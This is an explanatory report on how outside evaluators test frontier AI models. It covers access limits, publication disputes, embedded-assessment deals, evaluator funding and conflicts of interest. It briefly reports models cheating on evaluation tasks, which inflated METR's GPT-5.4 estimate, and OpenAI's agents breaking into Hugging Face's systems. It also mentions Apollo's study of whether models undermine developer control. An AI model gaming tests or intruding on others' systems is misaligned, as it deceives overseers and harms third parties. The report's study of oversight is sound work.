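The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

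In three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing benchmarks and try simple changes to the instructions, but they usually lack the time to design new tests, build a suitable harness or repeat failed runs. If an evaluator with a Friday deadline discovers on Wednesday that a fault in her harness caused Monday's failures, she has two days to fix it and rerun the tests. If she runs out of time, readers may mistake the fault for a limit of the model.

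A short window can also make a model look more capable than it is, because evaluators have less time to check suspicious successes. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell by more than half once reviewers disallowed successes the model had gained by cheating. An evaluator with less time might have published the higher estimate.

Longer windows also have drawbacks. The developer's staff must supervise the work, the release may slip, and the model may change so much in 20 days that the results no longer apply to the version customers receive. Evaluators could reduce the last problem by developing tests on an early version and repeating the most important ones on the final model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment inside the company, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Evaluators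 would then already know the company's systems when a new model was ready.

### How much a reader can rely on the finding

Two evaluators with the same access to a model may deserve different degrees of trust if one has checked the company's statements and the other has accepted them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

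- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline for frontier AI in general.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and an assessment of the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
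- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** take still less for granted. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that the version she received totals 85% of the folders. At AAL-2, she would also check whether the company has a better version in-house and whether its own tests gave a different result. She would need AAL-4 to rule out that the company had deliberately given her a weaker model.

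Charnock and colleagues use similar labels for an evaluator's level of access, from AL1 (black-box access with minimal information) to AL3 (white-box access with comprehensive information). More access to a model doesn't always bring more assurance. An evaluator could examine every calculation inside one model and still have to trust the company's claim that its staff aren't using a stronger one.

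Several contributors to the auditing paper work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that stand to gain from the access it recommends. But the paper concedes that nobody can yet audit at the two highest levels, so evaluators should not claim to have ruled out deception by a developer.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

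In October, however, Reuters reported that both companies had privately been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, and were still doing so as recently as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports, but it would redact confidential information. Evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

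Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer alone decides what is confidential, its right to redact may be almost as powerful as a veto. Some earlier terms were even stricter. According to METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. Readers can't tell whether those teams changed anything important.

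Evaluators may also hold back when no contract requires it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examine its records. The researchers had planned two days on site but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

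OpenAI redacted non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that while drafting and editing they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. Evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be tactful, even if their contract gives them full control of the text.

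### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

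Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question the redactions, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

This is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing, and METR is so far the only evaluator in it. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights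 after the review. Anthropic's other partnerships, including one with Accenture, are at an early stage.

METR's terms come close to what Amodei promised, but SecureBio's do not, even though SecureBio reviews some of the most dangerous capabilities a model could have. When an outside evaluator has examined an Anthropic model, readers should therefore check the evaluator's tier.

Excluding architecture probably matters little for most capability tests, since an evaluator can measure what a model does without knowing how its parts fit together. It could matter if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read. The chain of thought would then be weaker evidence, and METR might have to rely on Anthropic to disclose this.

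### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies the behaviour of AI systems. Goodfire, which OpenAI had reportedly considered buying, analyses the internal workings of models.

| Evaluator | Scope | Duration | Publication |
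|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | None reported | No separate terms reported |
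| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | Findings for the company and the public, but no public results about models used only in-house |
| Goodfire | Training runs, which it will help to monitor and debug | None reported | Some findings as the work proceeds, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

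(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for good results.)

These assessments mainly cover how models behave and how well OpenAI tests and monitors them, not how capable they are. For judging capabilities, the agreements matter more as precedents for access and publication. Transluce's later work may address capabilities more directly, because OpenAI intends to share how test results inform its release decisions.

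According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, evaluators may receive some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. METR had far less access for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The terms of Apollo's pilot are the best documented. Under the publication rules quoted by the blog thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*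 (2026) describes the right to explain conditions and limits in public as an essential part of the agreement.

The rule about employees keeps rumours out of the report. But suppose an employee tells Apollo about a worrying test result, OpenAI declines to confirm it and Apollo can't find the records. Apollo can then report only that OpenAI declined, so readers will know that information is missing but not whether it was serious.

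### Do OpenAI's terms match its pledge?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Many safety researchers said in November that the agreements fell far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

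Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessment teams. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but OpenAI itself acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed. thezvi welcomes the agreements as valuable work with credible partners, but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

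OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and ask OpenAI for a statement about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said evaluators would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

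Both sides can be right, because access can be deep in one area and closed in another. But if "employee-like" has its ordinary meaning, the critics have the better case. An employee can usually talk to colleagues without first checking a list, and can read what they write to one another. Anthropic's terms for METR are much closer to this kind of access. OpenAI's description of the agreements as a first phase will be more convincing if METR's second assessment goes ahead with a broad scope and Transluce gets the wider access planned for 2027.

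### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job.

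Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. The three researchers' published letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI disputes the dismissed researchers' account. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). KJZZ reports that the company said on X that it was still committed to bringing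 in outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter.

OpenAI has not published enough evidence for outsiders to judge between these accounts. Even if the company was justified, the dismissals could make its employees more cautious with evaluators. Employees who don't know exactly what their former colleagues did wrong can't be sure how to avoid it, so their safest course is to say very little. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would protect employees and give the company a clearer basis for discipline. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

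### What the limits protect and what they cost

Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict evaluators. The token probabilities that help evaluators study rare behaviour can also reveal a model's size and parts of its design. A helpful-only version of the model could help someone attack a network. A list of weaknesses in a developer's filters would be useful to criminals if it leaked. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

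Reuters reports that the companies discussed having their employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Observers would make leaks less likely, but staff may be less frank around them. The ban would be a serious constraint if it covered whole organisations, since the field has only a few dozen of them. If it applied only to individuals, METR could keep separate teams at Anthropic and OpenAI.

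Many other safeguards let evaluators see information under restrictions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could examine a model's internal calculations while the model stays on the company's servers, use accounts that expire automatically, and read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Brundage and colleagues would let only part of the team see some material, under a stricter confidentiality agreement, or have an AI system summarise what is too sensitive to share. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers on controlled terms. But some of the methods that would protect secrets best aren't ready yet. For example, secure enclaves, which let evaluators run calculations on data they can't read directly, still require everyone involved to be online at once.

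Some limits hardly affect a finding, while others make it almost worthless. The difference depends largely on who chooses what the evaluator doesn't see. Suppose a developer holds 1,000 transcripts of a model working on the receipts test, and an evaluator wants to know how often the model cheated. The developer releases 800 and withholds 200 as confidential, and the evaluator finds cheating in eight of the 800, or 1%.

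If chance determined which transcripts she saw, the other 200 probably contain no more than about six further cases, so the overall rate is likely to be between 0.8% and about 1.4%. If the developer chose them, she knows only that at least eight of the 1,000 involved cheating, and that all of the other 200 might have. The rate could therefore be anywhere from

8/1,000 = 0.8%

to

(8 + 200)/1,000 = 20.8%

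The developer may have had good reasons unrelated to cheating, in which case the true rate is probably still near 1%. But the evaluator can't confirm this. A developer that needs to limit how many transcripts it shares could let her choose them at random, which would reveal no more secrets on average and give a far more precise result.

Redacting a conclusion also does more damage than redacting the evidence for it. Readers who see a conclusion without its evidence have to trust the evaluator's judgement, but they at least know what that judgement is. Removing technical evidence will usually be enough for a company that fears leaks.

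### Access plans, arbitration and disclosure

An evaluator and a developer can prevent many disputes by writing an access plan before testing begins. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments that try to verify or disprove specific claims by the developer. An access plan could list the evidence each claim requires. If a company claims its model can't read card numbers from photographs, the evaluator needs at least a version of the model without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, the company's own results and time to improve the harness.

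The plan should also name the staff the evaluator can interview without an observer, the narrow categories of information the company may redact, and the deadline for the company's comments. Charnock and colleagues recommend a single contact person at the company for requests. Using the same terms for all evaluators would reduce negotiation. Brundage and colleagues point out that it would also make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor.

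OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's claims or provide further evidence about them. An evaluator whose plan covers only the claims a developer chose may miss a capability the developer didn't mention. Evaluators therefore need the right to add their own questions and to request more records as they learn what exists, as METR and Redwood did when they noticed the gaps in OpenAI's transcripts.

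Developers will sometimes refuse an evaluator's request for access. OpenAI's protocols include a procedure for resolving disputes, and GovAI calls for clear ways to escalate them. But these procedures don't help the evaluator if the developer makes the final decision. A central body could appoint an arbitrator with technical knowledge and a duty of confidentiality. The developer would state its reasons in writing, and the arbitrator would inspect the disputed material and look for the least intrusive way to answer the evaluator's question. For example, one member of the evaluation team might read a document on site, or the developer's staff might run a search while the evaluator watched. If no safe method existed, the arbitrator would uphold the refusal.

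Arbitration would have to be fast. A dispute lasting ten working days would use up half of a 20-day testing window, so the arbitrator should have only a few days to decide and be able to extend the window. Arbitration would also give one more person access to secrets, and a suitable person might be hard to find in such a small field. Under a voluntary agreement, a company could withdraw if it disliked a decision. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a few developers and that bodies to settle disputes are only beginning to form. Without legal backing, an arbitrator's main power would be to tell the public that a company had refused to comply.

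Even without a new institution, evaluators can disclose what they were unable to examine. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record with every finding what the review excluded and how this limits the conclusion. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR asked developers to be similarly open about access limits and redactions. In a good disclosure, evaluators list each important request the company refused, give the company's reason, and adjust the finding to match. For example, "The model cannot read card numbers" might become "The public version did not read card numbers in 300 attempts, and we could not test a version without safeguards."

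A list of refusals covers only what the evaluator knew to ask for. If nobody has told her about a stronger internal model, she can't report that she was unable to test it. A senior executive could therefore be required to sign a statement that the company has told her about every more capable version and every internal result that contradicts her findings. Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving the unredacted report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. They could then see whether the published version left out anything they needed to act on.

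## Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

An evaluator with good access and the right to publish may still go easy on a developer that decides whether to hire her again.

### How leniency wins contracts

Suppose the developer of the receipts model wants an outside evaluator to confirm that the model totals 95% of folders correctly. One evaluator includes faded receipts, counts refusals as failures and reports 88%. Another uses clean photographs and reports 96%. The developer hires the second evaluator next time, and other developers notice. The first evaluator must then relax her methods or lose work. This can happen without anyone lying or offering a bribe, and each choice that led to 96% is easy to defend.

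The pressure can be strong. If a client rehires an evaluator with probability *r* after each job, the expected number of jobs, including the first, is

1/(1 − r)

If a client has a 90% chance of rehiring a lenient evaluator after each job and a 50% chance of rehiring a strict one, the lenient evaluator can expect ten jobs and the strict one two. At a profit of $100,000 a job, the strict evaluator can expect to make $800,000 less from that client alone.

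When an evaluation tests for a dangerous capability, the convenient result is usually a low score, and the evaluator can get one just by stopping work on the harness early. Few readers will know how much more she could have improved it.

Credit ratings are the best-known example of this problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they wanted to sell. As Kalkar and colleagues explain, a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those grades until the housing market collapsed.

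Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite research that points to the payments, rather than a simple misjudgment of the housing market, as the reason the agencies' ratings were wrong. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

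### The Gujarat audit experiment

An experiment by Duflo and colleagues is the best evidence on whether auditors report differently when the company they examine no longer hires them.

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney smoke, and reported to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while doing the job properly at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

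The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. For a randomly chosen half of them, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system in four ways:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
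- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The changes support one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee and invent the readings. If the fee were too low, honest auditors would lose money.

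Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. Back-checks found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory complied. Under the new system, that figure was 23 percentage points lower, a drop of about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory under the new rules than at one under the old. The new rules therefore changed how auditors behaved rather than merely attracting more honest ones.

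About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator mainly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for these factories, so they had the most to fear from an honest report.

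The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because the same factories had polluted heavily before.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

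### What could carry over to AI evaluation

Fixed fees and assignment by a third party could also work for AI, with some changes. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all able to do much the same work. AI has a few dozen evaluators worldwide, and a specialist in biology can't replace one in hacking. The third party would have to choose at random from the evaluators qualified for each job, and for some jobs there may be only one.

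Frequent changes of evaluator would also waste effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's books. An embedded evaluator has even more to learn about a developer's internal systems. A single term of two or three years, which the developer can neither shorten nor renew, would give her time to learn without having to worry about renewal.

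Back-checks would be much harder to copy. A chimney is still there ten days later, and a second team can measure its smoke with the same equipment. Someone else can also rerun an automated AI benchmark if the developer keeps the exact version of the model and the evaluator keeps the harness. Even that can be expensive. Each of GPT-6 Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,300 and $49,800.

Repeating a test repeats its faults, so to check a claim that a model can't do something, a second team has to build its own harness and try hard to prove the claim wrong, which may take weeks. If the second team gets the model to do it, the first team may have been lenient, less skilled or unlucky. Some findings can't be repeated at all, such as what an embedded evaluator saw during a training run that has since ended.

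AI evaluators also produce fewer findings for anyone to check. If every visit has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents the readings on *n* visits has a probability of

1 − 0.8ⁿ

of facing at least one. For ten visits this is 89%. An evaluator who does three large assessments a year and shades all of them has only a 49% chance of facing a check. A central body would therefore need to check most of the important assessments, at least in part. Having a second person mark a random sample of transcripts would be a cheap start, and it would catch lenient marking, though not half-hearted elicitation.

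The accuracy bonus only works when the evaluator's answer can be checked against a correct one, which nobody has for most capability findings. Paying for each problem found would be a poor substitute because it would reward false alarms. Kalkar and colleagues advise against this and against paying more for a favourable result.

A factory in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit risked closure, and one with very bad results could lose its electricity. A developer in a voluntary scheme faces no such penalties, so more honest reports might do less to change its behavior, though they would still inform customers and governments.

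### METR's donations

METR avoids the problem of payment by not charging AI companies for its work. It says it has not accepted funding from them and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its funding comes mainly from donations by foundations and individuals, with some money from Britain's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*.

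METR has enough money to risk annoying a developer, but it would find it harder to replace the large numbers of free tokens that developers supply. It uses these tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR could buy tokens for public models, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased one.

Even when an evaluator is unpaid, the developer may have a say in its report. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement in September 2026, and Anthropic had an opportunity to review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

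Donations can also raise doubts about an evaluator's independence. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. As worded on its website, METR's ban on donations covers developers' employees but doesn't mention investors. An Anthropic investor who donated to METR could have a stake in what METR finds. But METR names many of its donors and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove, so outsiders can look for such cases.

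### Accenture and the open letter

Anthropic chose an existing business partner as its first embedded evaluator. In September 2026 it announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would evaluate Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly. AFP reports that Anthropic justified this by saying the work was important and urgent, and said that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources". The two companies also run a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025, so Accenture has a reason to protect Anthropic's reputation beyond wanting to keep the evaluation contract.

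A similar mix of roles contributed to an accounting failure at the energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Enron's collapse in the early 2000s wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

There is no public evidence that Accenture has softened a finding. It has many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic's business more easily than a small evaluator could, and it would suffer if those clients stopped trusting its work. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can keep auditors more honest in a market with a few large firms, but they add that in the United States reputation has not been enough to keep reporting reliable without supervision.

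On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators inside AI companies. The letter sets three minimum conditions. Frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment or other reward should depend on the evaluator's findings.

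Accenture appears to fail the condition on commercial business, unless the joint group is too small to count as significant. Direct payment is compatible with the letter as long as the fee is the same whatever the result. But a developer can still pay a fixed fee, wait for the report and then decide whether to offer another contract. Renewal is then a reward in practice, though the developer can always give another reason for its decision.

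A developer's power to choose its evaluators also affects those it doesn't pay. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that experts are concerned about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers. A non-profit that a developer doesn't invite back loses access, publicity and perhaps the interest of its donors.

### A benchmark paid for by a developer

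A developer can also pay for the test itself. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath and had privileged access to it, and both facts became public in January 2025.

OpenAI could have gained from its access to the FrontierMath problems without training on them, for instance by using them to choose which version of a model to release. None of this shows that OpenAI did so, but people who read the scores before the disclosure had no reason to consider the possibility.

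Public test questions leak into training data, so private companies have begun to write hidden tests. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 blog post for the machine learning conference ICLR, points out that these companies may also do business with the developers whose models they test, which can create a conflict of interest.

Very hard questions need expert authors, who have to be paid. If a developer pays them, the benchmark's makers can disclose this from the start and withhold a random share of the questions from the developer. Suppose the developer's model then solves 70% of the questions the developer could see and 50% of the withheld ones. With enough questions in each group, a gap that large would suggest that access had helped, while similar scores would be some reassurance that it hadn't.

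### Shares and future jobs

Even if an organisation takes no money from developers, its staff may have something to gain from them. Many people who can test AI models well have worked for a company that builds them, and may have been paid partly in shares. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees usually can't sell these shares until a set period has passed. An evaluator with $2 million in a developer's shares would lose $100,000 if her report cut their value by 5%.

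An evaluator may also hope to work for the developer one day. She might improve her chances, without hiding anything, just by leaving an awkward question for the next assessment. Readers can't rely on a conflict-of-interest statement to reveal this motive, because she may not have applied for a job or even decided that she wants one.

An organisation can bar staff who own shares in a developer from working on assessments of it, and require a gap of, say, a year before evaluators join a developer they have assessed. In such a small field, these rules may exclude the people who know the developer's systems best, and some engineers won't take a job that limits their next one. A sensible compromise is to let staff with conflicts of interest give technical advice on the record, while others decide what to test and what to conclude.

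### Ways to separate payment from choice

A developer can pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator. Drug companies in the United States have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, and they can't take a drug to a more lenient reviewer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an outside expert to review a bank or other firm it regulates, and the firm pays.

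Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory levy along these lines. AI companies would pay into a fund, and a committee independent of them would assign the evaluators, judging bids on expertise and security before comparing prices. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or missing qualifications, but couldn't pick the replacement. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat tests, similar to Gujarat's back-checks, that neither the company nor the original evaluator could veto.

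Kalkar and colleagues model the fee system partly on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors in the United States and collects compulsory fees from the companies they audit. But those companies still hire their own auditors, and in 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which someone else did the hiring. A fund that also assigned evaluators would go well beyond ordinary accounting practice, and the Gujarat experiment is the main evidence that it would work.

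Koivula and Tlaie would start sooner, with a voluntary fund. Each large developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would select and pay the evaluators. At the time of their proposal, in July 2025, the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, which gives

0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

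The payments would grow automatically with investment in AI. But a developer that rents its computing power might report little capital spending and so pay too little. Total spending on computing would be a fairer basis.

A voluntary fund can also lose its contributors. Meta reduced this risk for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, by putting $130 million into a trust to cover six years. Meta can't take the money back, so the Board can criticise the company without losing this year's budget, but it still needs Meta to top up the trust. An AI fund could likewise ask contributors for several years' money in advance.

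The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign each company an auditor. This would stop participating companies from choosing a lenient auditor, but companies that expect bad results could choose not to join. The clearinghouse would work better if large customers or insurers refused to deal with companies outside it.

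Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favours a competitive market of licensed verifiers that AI companies would opt into. If the companies can choose among the licensed verifiers, much depends on how strictly the government polices the licences. Gujarat's auditors were also licensed, and they often filed false reports until the other rules changed.

Philanthropy and public money can fund evaluators without any payment from developers. Donors already support METR, but Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to fund the whole field. A government can pay for work that no donor finds interesting, but ministers may cut the budget or pressure the institute that does the work.

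| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who could still weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract, as with Accenture | The developer | The developer | The developer, by not renewing |
| Donations, as with METR | Donors | The developer, by deciding whom to admit | Donors, by stopping; the developer, by refusing access |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Developers jointly | The fund | Developers, by leaving |
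| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Developers, by staying out; the government that oversees it |
| Compulsory levy | Developers, by law | An independent committee | Legislators, by changing the levy; the committee, if it grows too close to the industry |
| Public money | Taxpayers | The government | The government, by cutting the budget; the developer, unless the law guarantees access |

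The compulsory levy comes closest to the system that worked in Gujarat, but it needs a law. Until one passes, a developer could pay several years' fees into a trust and let an outside panel choose a qualified evaluator. Anthropic, which already favours pooled funding in the long term, could do this without waiting for its competitors.

The trust's terms would also have to guarantee access for whichever evaluator the panel chose. Otherwise the developer could admit the evaluators it liked quickly and keep the others waiting until the model was on sale.

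## Checking that evaluators are competent

An evaluator who takes no money from developers can still get the wrong answer. Suppose a trust pays her, an outside panel chose her, and she has no ties to the industry. If she tests a model on totalling folders of receipts and gives it an out-of-date currency table, it will fail on folders it could have totalled correctly. People will be more likely to believe the wrong result because she is independent.

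Buyers of evaluations find it hard to tell who is competent. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says an evaluator may have an impressive LinkedIn profile but no experience of this kind of work. Large companies therefore tend to call one of a few well-known evaluators. But Burgman and colleagues' workshops showed that reputation is weak evidence of skill.

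### Checks from other testing trades

Laboratories that test drinking water, blood or steel have the same problem, since few of their customers can repeat the measurements. These fields rely on four checks of a laboratory's competence.

- **Accreditation.** An outside body inspects a laboratory's staff, equipment, methods and records, usually against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. It accredits the laboratory for particular measurements, such as lead in drinking water, and comes back regularly.
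- **Proficiency tests.** An organiser sends many laboratories the same sample and compares their results with a value it already knows.
- **Comparison between laboratories.** If nobody knows the correct value, several laboratories measure the same thing and compare results. This exposes a laboratory that is out of line with the rest, but not a mistake they all make.
- **Repetition.** A second team repeats a real job, as the engineering colleges did with auditors' readings in Gujarat.

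Accreditation shows that a laboratory can produce sound results, but not that any particular result is right. Brundage and colleagues want accreditation for AI auditors, with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. An evaluator might then be accredited for automatically marked software tasks but not for biology. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

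### A proficiency test for AI evaluators

The usual score in a proficiency test is

z = (x − X)/σ

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* the reference value and σ the spread that the organiser accepts among competent laboratories. Suppose several experienced teams have run an open model on the receipts test thousands of times with a fixed harness, and agree that it totals 62% of folders correctly. The organiser accepts a spread of 3 percentage points. An evaluator who reports 71% gets

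z = (71 − 62)/3 = 3

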